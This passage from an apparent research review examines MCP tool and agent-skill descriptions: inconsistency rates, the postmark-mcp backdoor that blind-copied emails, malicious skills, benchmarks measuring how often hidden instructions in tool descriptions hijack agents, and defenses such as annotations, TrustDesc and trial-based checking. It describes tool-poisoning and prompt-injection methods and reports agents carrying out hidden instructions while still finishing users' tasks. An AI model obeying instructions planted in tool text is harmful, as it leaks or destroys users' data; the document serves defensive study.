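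The 195 working servers offered 2,766 tools, all with valid input schemas. Seven tools (0.3%) had no description, compared with 11.3% in Shi and colleagues' collection. The programming language may explain part of this gap, because Shi and colleagues studied Python servers, and the Python software kit can use a programmer's comment in the code as the tool's description. If the programmer wrote no comment, the model gets no description.

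Of the tools Afsar studied, 58.8% lacked the optional annotations that indicate, for example, whether a tool only reads data or can destroy it. Every server that offered tools annotated either all of them or none. In the hand-picked set, 41.5% of tools lacked annotations, so studies of popular servers may give too favorable a picture. A model has to infer an unannotated tool's side effects from the rest of its description.

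Each study therefore represents a different part of the MCP world.

| Study | What it examined | What the sample represents |
|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | 856 tools on 103 servers | Major servers |
| Wang and colleagues | 10,831 servers, collected by March 2025 | Public servers early in MCP's history |
| Shi and colleagues | 19,200 tools on 2,214 servers | Public servers written in Python |
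| Afsar | 2,766 tools on 195 servers, August 2026 | Registry servers from npm that start without credentials |

None of these samples covers companies' private servers or weights tools by how often people use them. The 9.93% is therefore a share of published tools, not the chance that an agent will rely on an inconsistent description in a given task. Afsar's is the only random sample from the official registry, but the kind of server he could test fell from 35.1% to 30.7% of the registry in 39 days as remote servers multiplied. He also didn't check whether the descriptions were true.

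### Real descriptions and benchmark descriptions

Afsar compared his 2,766 real tools with those in BFCL v4 and UltraTool, two benchmarks that test how well models use tools. In BFCL, 68.8% of the entries had exactly the same name and description as another entry, compared with 85.6% in UltraTool and 0.4% among the real tools. Some of this repetition is deliberate, since a benchmark can test one tool with many requests, but the benchmarks still contain far fewer distinct descriptions than entries.

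After removing exact copies, Afsar looked for near-copies by comparing the words and word pairs in each tool's name and description. He found a near-copy for 16.7% of BFCL's tools, 2.8% of real tools and 0.3% of UltraTool's. Nearly all of BFCL's near-copies came from separate tasks, while all of those among real tools came from a single server, as when a developer writes similar text for creating and listing the same records. BFCL is more repetitive than real tools but UltraTool is less so, so the comparison doesn't support a general claim about invented tools.

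The method compares words, not meanings, so it would miss two email tools that do the same thing but have different descriptions. Those are the cases where wording can influence an agent's choice. Li and colleagues point out that most benchmarks have one correct tool for each request. A model could score perfectly on such a test and still choose the tool with the most flattering description when several would work.

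### Carelessness or intent

Most inconsistencies are probably not malicious, although nobody has counted. Shi and colleagues say that many of their cases arose without an attacker, but they didn't try to establish each developer's intentions. Their results fit carelessness well. Developers who describe planned features and never build them would produce overclaiming, the most common problem. On servers with several inconsistent tools, 66.01% of those tools had the server's most common subtype of inconsistency, which suggests that developers repeat their own habits or copy their own templates.

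Descriptions can also be wrong by accident because they are out of date. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, tracked the official registry for 89 days. Within 30 days, 11.9% of server entries changed, but only 3.3% got a new description. This is weak evidence that tool descriptions go out of date, because the registry's description summarizes the whole server in at most 100 characters. A summary that short can stay true through many updates, and Bharti didn't observe the longer tool descriptions or the code.

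The subtypes don't reveal intent either. Overclaiming can come from optimism, but it can also attract models to a tool they shouldn't choose. An undisclosed report to an analytics service may be routine for the developer and still send out data the user wanted to keep private. If a trading tool places orders without the promised approval, its developer may have forgotten to write that step or left it out on purpose, and the model reads the same description either way. Whether any of this does harm when the tool runs is a separate question.

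## Tool descriptions written to mislead

Some developers deliberately write misleading tool descriptions, using two methods that researchers and news reports often treat as one. One is to hide instructions in the description that direct the model to do something unrelated to the tool's advertised job. The other is to describe the tool falsely, making it sound ordinary and leaving out what its code will do to the user.

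### Why a false description is harder to spot

An attacker who publishes an exchange-rate tool could use hidden instructions or a false description to steal a user's private files. With hidden instructions, the tool's description directs the model to open the files with another tool that the user trusts, and the exchange-rate tool may never run. With a false description, the text mentions only exchange rates, but when the model calls the tool to look up a rate for the user, the tool's code also copies the files.

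Hidden instructions that mention private files give a careful reader some evidence of an attack, because an honest exchange-rate tool has no reason to mention them. A false description may give no evidence, because the attacker can copy an honest tool's description word for word. A malicious tool is then as likely to have that description as an honest one, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1. If one exchange-rate tool in a thousand steals files, the chance that this one does is still one in a thousand after the model reads the description, however capable the model is.

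In *MalTool*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) give three conditions for an attack of this kind: a user must install the tool, the agent must select it, and its code must contain the harmful behavior. The name and description help with the first two, but the harm is in the code, which the model doesn't see. Hu and colleagues note that earlier research had concentrated on the first two conditions and largely neglected the code. *Spoofing the Toolbox* (2026) studies how attackers could automatically refine a malicious tool's description so that agents prefer the tool but the description still reads as honest.

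The two methods also need different remedies. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) lists 38 threats to MCP and groups them by the kind of countermeasure each one needs. Hidden instructions are in a group that requires checking the text. Malicious packages, and tools that change their behavior after a user has approved them, are in another group, which requires proof of who published the tool and that no one has altered it.

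### An email tool that copied every message

The best-documented case of a false description is postmark-mcp, a package on npm that let AI assistants send email through Postmark, an email service. The security firm Koi reports that 15 versions worked as they should. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to the developer's server. According to The Hacker News (2025), that version came out on September 17, 2025.

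Postmark confirms the secret copying and denies any involvement. It had never published its MCP server on npm, and it accuses the developer of impersonating the company to build trust before adding the backdoor. Koi found that the developer had taken the code from Postmark's official server, which was available elsewhere, and published it under the same name. It is unclear whether he planned the theft from the start. He didn't answer Koi's questions. He deleted the package from npm, but this didn't help people who had already installed it.

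Koi reports that nothing else changed in version 1.0.16. The description had been accurate for 15 versions, and it became false without anyone editing it. A model that compared the old and new descriptions would have found no difference, and it would have seen the emails go out normally.

The extent of the damage is much less certain. The package had about 1,500 downloads a week. Koi guesses that a fifth of these were in active use, at about 300 organizations that together sent 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. Koi, which sells protection against such packages, reached these estimates by multiplying assumptions together.

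### Skills that do more than they advertise

Attackers have also published malicious agent skills. A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that teaches an agent a task. The scripts run on the user's computer with the user's permissions.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills from two public registries and found suspicious patterns in 4,287. They ran those in isolated containers, with fake passwords and keys as bait, and reviewed by hand the 762 that showed signs of misbehavior. They confirmed that 157 were malicious. One was a calculator that gave an attacker remote control of the computer, and another was an email skill that secretly copied every message to an attacker, much as postmark-mcp did. In 115 of the 157, the researchers saw behavior that nobody could have inferred from the public description. The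 registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

The 157 confirmed malicious skills make up 0.16% of the collection, but the true share is probably higher. Liu, Chen and colleagues examined another 413 suspicious skills that they had not confirmed as malicious, and found that 93.2% contained triggers that the one-minute test hadn't set off. They don't establish how many of these skills would have done harm.

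One actor was behind 54.1% of the 157 malicious skills, so their number also doesn't show how many developers are dishonest. *MalSkillBench* (2026) found that two accounts had published 81% of 703 malicious skills from another registry, ClawHub. Most of those skills offered a harmless-looking task but falsely claimed that the user or agent had to install another program first.

Only 8 of the 157 confirmed skills used both main techniques, which were downloading and running outside code and trying to override the agent's instructions. Another 110 used only the first, and 16 used only the second. This split only loosely resembles the one between false descriptions and hidden instructions. An agent reads a skill's whole instruction file, and 84.2% of the individual problems that Liu, Chen and colleagues recorded were in those files rather than in scripts. A skill therefore gives a careful reader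 more information than the short description of an MCP tool does. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) reports that attackers have responded by concealing the text as well.

Tools that were harmless at first and later turned malicious have appeared again, on a larger scale. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported that the security firm Zenity Labs had found attackers cloning existing skills and later adding code to steal credentials. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) describes a June demonstration in which the security firm AIR got a harmless fake skill past scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA. AIR claims the skill reached 26,000 agents.

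### What the benchmarks measure

Most of the real cases above depended on harmful code behind an innocent description. Most of the laboratory evidence concerns hidden instructions. Four benchmarks have measured how often attacks through MCP succeed:

- MCPTox, from Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*
- MCP-TDP, from Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Manual Lies*
- MCP Security Bench, from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*
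- MCP-SafetyBench, from Zong, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-SafetyBench*

The last column of the table gives the average attack success rate of the least and the most vulnerable model.

| Benchmark | Attacks tested | Test cases | Models | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCPTox | Hidden instructions | 1,312 or 1,348 | 20 | 5.1 to 72.8 |
| MCP-TDP | Hidden instructions | 32 | 8 | 72.3 to 99.7 |
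| MCP Security Bench | Both, and others | 2,000 | 9 | 19.7 to 60.9 |
| MCP-SafetyBench | Both, and others | 245 | 13 | 29.8 to 48.2 |

*MCPTox* uses 353 real tools from 45 live servers. In each test, the model receives one server's tools, one tool with a poisoned description, and a harmless user request. The attack succeeds only if the model tries to use a legitimate tool for the attacker's purpose. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, had the highest attack success rate, 72.8%, and the average was 36.5%. *MCPTox* lists 20 models, but only 16 are distinct because four were tested both with and without reasoning. The preprint reports 1,312 test cases and the 2026 AAAI conference version reports 1,348, but the servers, tools and top rate are the same in both.

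Models almost never recognized the attacks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in less than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the hidden instructions. In 18.9% of the failures, the model called the poisoned tool itself. The benchmark doesn't count these calls as successful attacks, but they would still concern a real user.

Success rates also depend heavily on how researchers write the attacks. Wang, Gao and colleagues took malicious instructions that an older benchmark had placed in tool results and moved them into tool descriptions. Against Qwen3-8B with reasoning enabled, 0.1% of these attacks succeeded, compared with 41.8% of those written for MCPTox. Rates from different benchmarks therefore aren't comparable.

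MCP-TDP is much smaller, but it runs the tools. Liu, Tang and colleagues tested agents in a sealed environment, ran each of the 32 cases five times, and then checked the files and logs for actual damage. GPT-4o carried out the hidden instructions almost every time. The models also completed at least 91% of the users' own requests on average, so users would often have seen no sign of a problem. In some runs, DeepSeek and Claude models detected the damage afterward and tried to undo it, which can help with a deleted file but not with a leaked one.

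Familiarity seems to have made the attacks in MCP-TDP more effective. They succeeded 95.2% of the time when the researchers altered the description of an established tool, and 82.8% when they introduced a new one. Liu, Tang and colleagues suggest that agents examine a new tool more closely. If so, models are a little more careful with unfamiliar tools, but not careful enough to stop most of the attacks. But the researchers also disguised the instructions differently in the two conditions, which may explain some or all of the gap.

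### Attacks without hidden instructions

MCP Security Bench covers 12 types of attack, including misleading names, promotional wording and false error messages. Hidden instructions in a description, used alone, succeeded only 17.0% of the time on average. The most successful attack, at 74.0%, used a tool with an input field for information it didn't need. Such a field doesn't look like a command, since legitimate tools have input fields too. However, the paper's example of this information is the language model's name, which many users would not mind revealing. The figure therefore doesn't show that models would reveal passwords as often.

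A model that resisted one attack could still be vulnerable to others. Llama 3.3 70B never followed hidden instructions in a description, yet the attacks as a whole had an average success rate of 46.6% against it. Claude Sonnet 4 followed hidden instructions 66.9% of the time. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested promotional wording only in combination with a second attack, so its effect alone can't be determined from their results.

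MCP-SafetyBench gives each agent a multi-step task on real servers, such as financial analysis or web search, and adds one of 20 types of attack. Some of these attacks resemble false descriptions. Averaged over the 13 models, attacks using tools with names similar to trusted ones succeeded about 50% of the time, and those using promotional wording about 48%. A safety reminder in the prompt made both more likely to succeed. Hidden instructions that redirected the model to a different tool succeeded 70.6% of the time, but the other five types of hidden instruction averaged 19.1%. These results don't establish whether hidden instructions are generally more effective than misleading names and promotional wording.

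The attacks most like postmark-mcp use a tool that works properly at first and then changes. They succeeded about 44% of the time, but the figure seems to rest on only seven cases. An attack can fail simply because the agent never calls the tool or makes a mistake of its own, so the failures don't necessarily mean that the models recognized the deception.

None of the four benchmarks directly measures the simplest kind of false description, where ordinary text hides harmful code and the model has no honest alternative to compare it with. There may be little to measure, because a model that calls the tool for its advertised purpose is acting reasonably on what it can see, and the result would depend on the code.

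### Are more capable models easier to fool?

All four benchmark papers suggest that more capable models are often more vulnerable. Liu, Tang and colleagues call this the "Paradox of Capability". The proposed explanation is that a model that follows instructions well also follows an attacker's instructions well, while a weaker model may fail to carry out the attack. This is plausible for hidden instructions, but it doesn't apply to a false description, which gives the model no extra instructions to follow.

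The best evidence comes from MCPTox, which tested four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 with reasoning on and off. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Qwen3 model (parameters) | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 14.0 | 41.8 |
| 14 billion | 5.1 | 27.1 |
| 32 billion | 23.7 | 58.5 |
| 235 billion | 17.2 | 50.6 |

Reasoning raised the success rate by 22 to 35 percentage points at every model size. Both conditions used the same weights, so differences in training can't explain the change. Wang, Gao and colleagues also excluded invalid outputs from the calculation, so the lower rates don't simply reflect garbled tool calls.

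Size had a less consistent effect. Wang, Gao and colleagues point out that the 32-billion-parameter model was more vulnerable than the 8-billion one. But the 14-billion model was the least vulnerable of the four, and the largest was less vulnerable than the 32-billion one. Comparisons between developers are no clearer. Microsoft's Phi-4, a fairly small model, had a rate of 70.2%, about twice that of the stronger Claude 3.7 Sonnet (34.3%).

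In MCP Security Bench, Qwen3 is a direct counterexample, with an average rate of 47.2% for the 8B model and 27.1% for the larger 30B model. Llama 3.1's rate rose slightly with size, from 19.7% at 8 billion parameters to 23.4% at 70 billion. Llama 3.3 70B, a later release of the same size, reached 46.6%, so the change in training appears to have mattered far more than the increase in size.

The claim in MCP-TDP depends partly on treating GPT-4o as the best reasoner in the group. GPT-4o dates from May 2024 and doesn't reason at length before answering. DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were stronger reasoners and had lower attack success rates than GPT-4o, though Gemini's was still 98.0%. Qwen3 32B, which had the lowest rate in the benchmark, does fit the claim, since Liu, Tang and colleagues attribute some of its apparent safety to its inability to follow the more complicated attacks.

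Zong and colleagues offer a statistical argument instead. Across their 13 models, those that completed more tasks resisted fewer attacks, with a correlation of −0.572. But they measured task completion while the models were under attack, when stopping for safety reasons can leave a task unfinished. They also list how often the same models completed tasks without any attack, which is a better measure of capability. With those figures, the correlation is weak and positive, about 0.12. GPT-5 completed by far the most tasks without attacks, 45.9%, and attacks on it succeeded 37.6% of the time, slightly below average. Claude Sonnet 4 completed the second most tasks and had the second-lowest attack success rate.

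Zong and colleagues found no significant difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models either. Their comparison is weaker than the one in MCPTox because it compares models with different training and developers. But their attacks were more varied, and reasoning may make a model more likely to follow hidden instructions without affecting how it responds to a misleading name.

Carrying out hidden instructions takes some ability, so very weak models can look safe only because they can't do it. Among models that can, the evidence doesn't show that greater capability makes a model more vulnerable. Training seems to matter at least as much as capability, and developers can change it.

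The newest models in the four benchmarks, GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.1, came out in August 2025, so the 72.8% for o1-mini is no guide to how often hidden instructions would fool a current agent. The AgentBoundary tests give some reason to expect improvement, since GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 almost never carried out forbidden tasks that looked routine. But those tests examined whether agents stay within their permissions, and an agent can do that only if it knows what its actions will do. With postmark-mcp, the user had authorized the agent to send the email, and nothing in the description indicated that anyone else would receive a copy.

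## Ways to check a description before relying on it

A useful check has to use information from outside the description, such as who published the tool, what its code does or what happens when it runs. For example, reading postmark-mcp's description more carefully would not have revealed that the tool secretly copied emails.

### Rules about sources

The easiest check is to ask where a description came from. MCP has a rule about the source of a tool's optional annotations. A post on the standard's official blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026) lists four yes-or-no annotations, which indicate whether a tool only reads data, whether its changes can destroy anything, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool deals with the outside world. An application can use them to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. For example, it might run a read-only tool at once but show a warning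 before running a destructive one.

If a tool has no annotations, the application should assume the worst on all four points. This default matters because most tools in Afsar's random sample had no annotations. Applications differ in how strictly they follow it.

The annotations are only hints, because a server can mark a tool as read-only and then delete the user's files. While the design was under review, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how an application could use a flag that it couldn't trust. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, wanted applications to ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The specification compromised by requiring applications to distrust the hints by default but letting them rely on the hints more when they have good reason to trust the server. The documentation for MCP's C# software kit, Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, is closer to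 Hosmer's view and tells applications never to base decisions about using a tool on annotations from an untrusted server.

The November 2025 version of the specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), extends this distrust to "descriptions of tool behavior such as annotations". Taken literally, this wording includes the explanatory text a model uses to choose its tools. A model can't ignore that text as easily as an application can ignore a flag, because it would have little else to base its choice on.

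The rule also depends on knowing which servers deserve trust. According to the blog post, most applications trust any server the user decides to install, which would include postmark-mcp. A company that runs its own servers can judge this better because it knows who wrote the tools. The source labels Xiao used to counter false warnings depended on the same kind of knowledge.

Asking the user to approve a tool still relies on the description, because most users would learn from it what the tool does. The November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol requires the user's explicit consent before any tool runs, and recommends that users understand what a tool does before they authorize it. Someone who had to approve every email sent through postmark-mcp would have approved them all, since each was an email they wanted to send. According to the blog post, many developers of autonomous agents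 also regard confirmation requests as friction and prefer to run the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits the damage it can do.

A sandbox or a block on network access works even if the description is false, so the post recommends such controls wherever someone needs a guarantee. They suit some tools better than others. A file converter can run without a network connection, but an email tool needs one to send messages.

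### Authority and reliability

A rule about sources can govern whose requests a model carries out or, separately, whose statements it believes. A user has the authority to ask for a product listing for a sensor but may be wrong that the sensor is waterproof. A thermometer reading has no authority over the model but may be the best evidence of a room's temperature.

Hidden instructions work when a model fails to keep track of who has authority. In a demonstration mentioned in the blog post, researchers planted text in the description of a calendar event. The agent could read the calendar with one tool and run code with another, and together these were enough for an attack. According to the post, models follow instructions in the material they read and can't reliably tell an attacker's instructions from the user's.

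A model that gave tool descriptions no authority would resist such attacks, but it would still have to decide whether the descriptions were true. The description of postmark-mcp contained no instructions, so denying it authority would have changed nothing. The opposite mistake is to treat a text as false because it has no authority. A model should not take instructions from a web page, but the page may well have the correct date, as the news pages that Gemini 3 rejected did.

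The calendar attack also shows a limit of checking tools one at a time. Every description in it could have been accurate. The danger came from combining access to private data, exposure to outside text and a way to send information out, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". A tool that searches a user's email is fairly safe alone but much less safe alongside a tool that can post to the web. In March 2026, five proposals for new or related annotations were open, and several of them would help an application detect when a session contains all three elements, although the annotations would still be claims by the server.

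### A new description from the code

In *TRUSTDESC*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid trusting the developer's description of a tool by replacing it. Their program, TrustDesc, has a language model write a new description from the tool's source code, and the agent reads that instead. The checker that Shi and colleagues built leaves the description in place and flags a mismatch for somebody to resolve.

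The program takes a tool's name and its server's code, finds the function where the tool begins, and follows the calls from there to collect the code that the tool could reach. A model then removes the parts that can never run for that tool. For example, one tool that searches for scientific papers uses shared code that can filter by year, but the tool never passes a year to it. If the filter stayed in, the model might wrongly write that the tool can search by year.

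A dishonest developer could plant praise in the code to influence a model's description of it, so the program first deletes all comments, cuts names to 20 characters and filters out promotional words such as "best". A model then writes a summary, a list of functions and an exact account of the inputs.

In the last stage, the program tests the draft by turning each testable statement into a small task. An agent carries out the task with the real tool, and a model checks the log to determine whether the statement is true. According to the draft for one spreadsheet tool, the tool would add a missing equals sign to a formula. The tool instead returned an error when the agent tried this, and the program corrected the description.

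Ye and colleagues tested the method on 52 tools from 12 MCP servers, with four different models writing the descriptions. An agent running on Gemini 3 Flash then attempted 208 tasks. It completed 84.1% of them with the developers' descriptions and an average of 87.7% with the new ones, a gain of seven or eight tasks. The design may have slightly favored the new descriptions, because half of the tasks came from them. Still, the result shows that an agent can perform just as well without the developers' descriptions.

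Writing a tool's description with Gemini 3 Flash cost 1.3 cents and took about 26 seconds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost 10.6 cents per tool, and GPT-5.2 took 97 seconds. The final testing stage accounted for around 70% of both the time and the cost. Using the full descriptions raised the cost of running the agent by only 0.3%.

A harder test paired each of 12 tools with a worse copy of itself. If the descriptions had not shown the difference, the agent would have chosen the copy about half the time. It chose copies with one function disabled 18.8% of the time and copies without their security checks 41.6% of the time. The new descriptions therefore gave the agent much better information about a tool's functions than about its safety.

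In at least one case, though, reading the code revealed a safeguard that the developer had never mentioned: a spreadsheet tool blocked certain unsafe formulas. An agent given the original description would try such a formula, get an error, and then write it with a second tool that had no such check. Once the description mentioned the safeguard, the agent could decline the task before calling any tool.

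The method also removed the manipulative wording from all seven published attacks that Ye and colleagues collected. They then had a model rename functions and variables over 15 rounds to make a tool more attractive. The agent chose the renamed tool between 44.7% and 67.4% of the time, with no upward trend. An attacker could therefore gain some advantage in some rounds but could not increase it by running more.

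All this assumes that the code itself is not malicious. Ye and colleagues leave data-stealing tools to malware scanners and argue that attackers rarely put harmful code in tools. But the postmark-mcp case and the 157 malicious skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed suggest that it happens often enough to matter. A description written from version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp might well have mentioned the blind copy, since the line that added it was in the code, but one written from an earlier version would not have. The program would therefore have to run again after every update.

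This kind of check also needs the source code, which remote servers don't supply. Ye and colleagues picked 20 servers at random and had to drop eight because they were remote or required a paid account. Remote servers are becoming more common in the official registry, so the share of tools that can be checked this way may be shrinking.

### Learning a tool by using it

An agent without a tool's code can still try the tool and see what it does. *OPAQUETOOLSBENCH* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for this, built from tools with missing or uninformative descriptions. Some are simple functions, such as one that fetches the weather, whose names have been replaced by labels like "function_1". Others are chess engines that suggest moves, or search tools that each cover a different part of a document collection.

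In the ToolObserver method, an agent attempts a task with whatever tool descriptions it has. A second model, the editor, then reads the record of calls, results and errors and rewrites the descriptions, and the agent tries again. For the simple functions, the editor has no access to the right answers, as is usual with a new tool. For chess and search, it learns from practice tasks with known answers or scores.

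The table shows GPT-5's results with the starting, learned and true descriptions. For the functions, the figures are the percentage of tasks completed; for chess, the percentage of turns on which it picked the best engine; and for search, the percentage of answers that were correct.

| Tools | Starting description | Learned description | True description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple functions, inputs not documented | 0 | 86 | 95 |
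| Chess engines, each good in one phase of the game | 23.5 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| Chess engines of different strength | 24.9 | 29.1 | 100 |
| Nine specialized search tools | 18.1 | 21.9 | 22.5 |
| The same, plus one that searches everything | 21.8 | 22.1 | 27.8 |

Trial and error worked very well for the simple functions. GPT-5 had been calling them without any inputs, and the error messages were enough to show what was missing. Even with the function's description also removed, this approach reached 80%, compared with 44% for an older method that practices with each tool in isolation. ToolObserver also used much less text because it explored only the tools a task required.

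It did much worse when a single result revealed little. A chess engine always returns a legal move, but it may take several turns to see whether the move was good. In the practice games, the agent chose an engine for each of ten moves, and the editor then saw how the position had changed. If the agent had used several engines, the editor had to guess which one was responsible for the change.

Some of its guesses were wrong. One engine plays strongly in the opening and then makes random legal moves, but its learned description recommends it for "simplified positions, especially endgames". The learned descriptions of the three engines of different strength present them as having different styles, with the weakest suited to decisive attacks and the strongest to careful defense. None says that one engine is simply better than the others. When given the true descriptions, GPT-5 picked the strongest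 engine every time.

Hallinan and colleagues consider the learned chess descriptions successful at capturing when to use each tool. With the specialized engines, the agent's playing strength rose from 728 to 1,020 on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, compared with 1,411 when it had the true descriptions. But the learned description of the opening engine is false, and it is a new error that an honest model introduced while writing from real experience. An agent that reads the description later would have no reason to doubt it.

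### When a trial is the wrong test

The tools in the benchmark are harmless, so a wrong call wastes only time. A tool that transfers money, deletes files or sends messages can do damage the first time it is used. The trading tool was described as asking for approval, but it bought shares without asking, so testing it with a real account would have resulted in an unapproved purchase. Lighting the charcoal heater in a bedroom would be a similarly dangerous way to test its safety claim.

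An MCP server can annotate a tool as read-only, which would suggest that it is safe to try, but an agent that doubts the server's description has the same reason to doubt the annotation. The agent can instead test the tool where the tool can't do harm, such as on copies of files, with a test account, or in a sealed container with fake passwords as bait, as Liu, Chen and colleagues did with suspicious skills.

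A safe trial may also miss the harm. The weather tool that kept a record of its users returned correct weather, and postmark-mcp delivered every email, so an agent that judged them by their results would have approved both. Someone has to monitor files and network connections as well as the answer to detect the problem.

Rare harm is difficult to rule out by testing. If a tool misbehaves in 3% of uses, the chance of seeing nothing wrong in 100 trials is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. A hundred clean trials are fairly good evidence that the rate is below 3%, but much weaker evidence that it is below 1%. The calculation also assumes that the tool stays the same. The first 15 versions of postmark-mcp would have passed any number of trials, but testing them would not have revealed the harm in the sixteenth.

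### What agents do on their own

These methods all require someone to set them up. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (Gao and Chen, 2026) examined what coding agents do in ordinary work, using records of 557 real sessions, most of them with Claude Code. Of the 94,813 recorded actions, 3,033 involved documentation.

Gao and Chen found no case in which an agent visibly checked its work against documentation. This result depends on their definition of a check, which was roughly reading documentation and then running a test or a build (the step that turns code into a working program). Agents did run a test within three actions of consulting a document in 0.5% of cases, compared with 2.2% after other actions. The gap remained after Gao and Chen adjusted for the stage of the work.

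The records include tool calls but not what the model considered before making them. An agent could have compared its code with a manual in its reasoning, and the comparison would not appear in the records. It may also have had little need to compare them, since a project's own tests check code more directly than prose does. Checking code against a manual also assumes the manual is right, and Gao and Chen did not measure whether agents ever test the manual itself.

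The closest evidence on how agents check descriptions is what they did after something failed. In 2,034 failures, they first read code 31.0% of the time, retried the same thing 19.9% of the time, and read documentation 5.4% of the time. Reading the code is a good way to discover that a description is wrong, although the records don't show whether agents read it for that purpose. They wouldn't be able to read the code of a remote tool.

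Agents also wrote documentation almost as often as they consulted it (1,401 actions against 1,615). A quarter of all documentation activity involved working notes, such as plans and logs agents keep for themselves. If an agent copies a claim from a manual into its notes without checking it, the agent can later encounter that claim as part of its own record, possibly without the name of the source.

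### From a wrong description to a failed task

An unchecked error doesn't always do harm. In *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for contradictions in 575 agent skills, both between a skill's documents and its code and among the documents themselves. They confirmed 1,182 contradictions, and about two thirds of the skills had at least one. For example, one skill for drawing charts was described as sorting the data first, but its example code didn't.

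They then built 49 tasks, each around one real fault, and had three models attempt every task without the skill, with the faulty skill, and with only that fault repaired. Programs, not models, graded the results. The first three columns give the average percentage of checks passed.

| Model | No skill | Faulty skill | Repaired skill | Runs that failed because of the fault (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
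| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.4 | 74.1 | 87.7 | 30 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 49.8 | 70.7 | 79.2 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.9 | 87.0 | 89.3 | 12 |

Every model scored 18 to 21 points higher with a faulty skill than with none. Refusing any skill that contained an error would have lowered scores more than the errors did. However, the comparison covers honest mistakes in otherwise useful skills, and a skill that steals passwords may also help with the task.

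The models read the skill in 97.1% of runs, so they differed in what they did next. DeepSeek ran into the faulty behavior and still got the affected part right in 56% of its runs, compared with 27% for Haiku and 22% for Qwen. Fan and colleagues attribute this gap to DeepSeek's greater ability. That is plausible, but the comparison covers only three models, and Qwen ran in a compressed form.

Overclaiming, where a description lists functions that the code lacks, caused the most trouble. It led Haiku to fail in half of the cases and DeepSeek in 22%. When the documents and the code contradicted each other, the models recovered in 13 of 18 cases, perhaps because a contradiction is easier to see than a missing function. Overclaiming was also the most common mismatch that Shi and colleagues found in MCP tools, so the most frequent fault may be one of the hardest for an agent to notice.

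The failure rates would be lower in everyday use, because Fan and colleagues chose tasks that relied on the faulty part of the skill and made the inputs large enough that working around the skill took a lot of effort. The fault wouldn't affect a user whose task never involves that part. Repairs also sometimes made results worse. In 28 of the 441 paired runs, the model failed the relevant check with both the faulty and repaired versions, and did worse overall with the repaired one.

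An agent also has to notice a problem before it can recover from it. A capable model may catch a missing function or an unsorted chart, since these can show up in the output. Neither the agent nor the grading program would have seen anything wrong when an email was secretly copied, because the copy doesn't appear in the output.

### When a check is worth its cost

Whether to check a particular description depends on the stakes. A simple rule is to check when

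chance that the description is false × loss if it is false > cost of checking

For example, suppose a description has a 10% chance of being wrong, relying on a wrong one would lose $100, and checking costs $1. The expected loss from not checking is $10, so checking is worthwhile. With the same chance and cost, checking stops being worthwhile once the loss falls below $10, which might be the case for a tool that reports the weather. With a loss of $100, checking is worthwhile as long as the chance of error is above 1%.

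The rule assumes that the check catches every false description, never rejects a true one and leaves time to avoid the loss. Real checks do worse. Suppose that a check catches 80% of false descriptions and wrongly rejects 5% of true ones, and that the user loses 10 each time a true one is rejected. The check then prevents an expected loss of 8 (0.10 × 0.80 × 100) and causes an expected loss of 0.45 (0.90 × 0.05 × 10). Subtracting 1 for the check itself leaves the user 6.55 better off.

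A check that can't detect the problem isn't worth even a little effort, however large the possible loss. Rereading the description of postmark-mcp was a check of this kind. If one use can do the full damage, a live trial before a single use isn't worth running either, because the trial carries the same expected loss of 10 that it was meant to prevent. A trial can make sense for a tool that the user will call thousands of times, if the harm from one bad call is small.

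Measured costs suggest that checking should often be worth the money where the code is available. A TrustDesc description costs 1.3 cents, and Shi and colleagues found an inconsistency in about 10% of published tools. If a tool has a 10% chance of a mismatch and the new description always corrects it, checking saves money when the average loss from a mismatch is more than 13 cents. Many of the inconsistencies were minor, so the average loss could be 13 cents or less for some tools.

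The user can also reduce the possible loss instead of looking for the error. If a payment tool can spend at most 5 unless someone raises the limit, a 10% chance of a false description means an expected loss of at most 0.5, so a check that costs 1 is no longer worth making.
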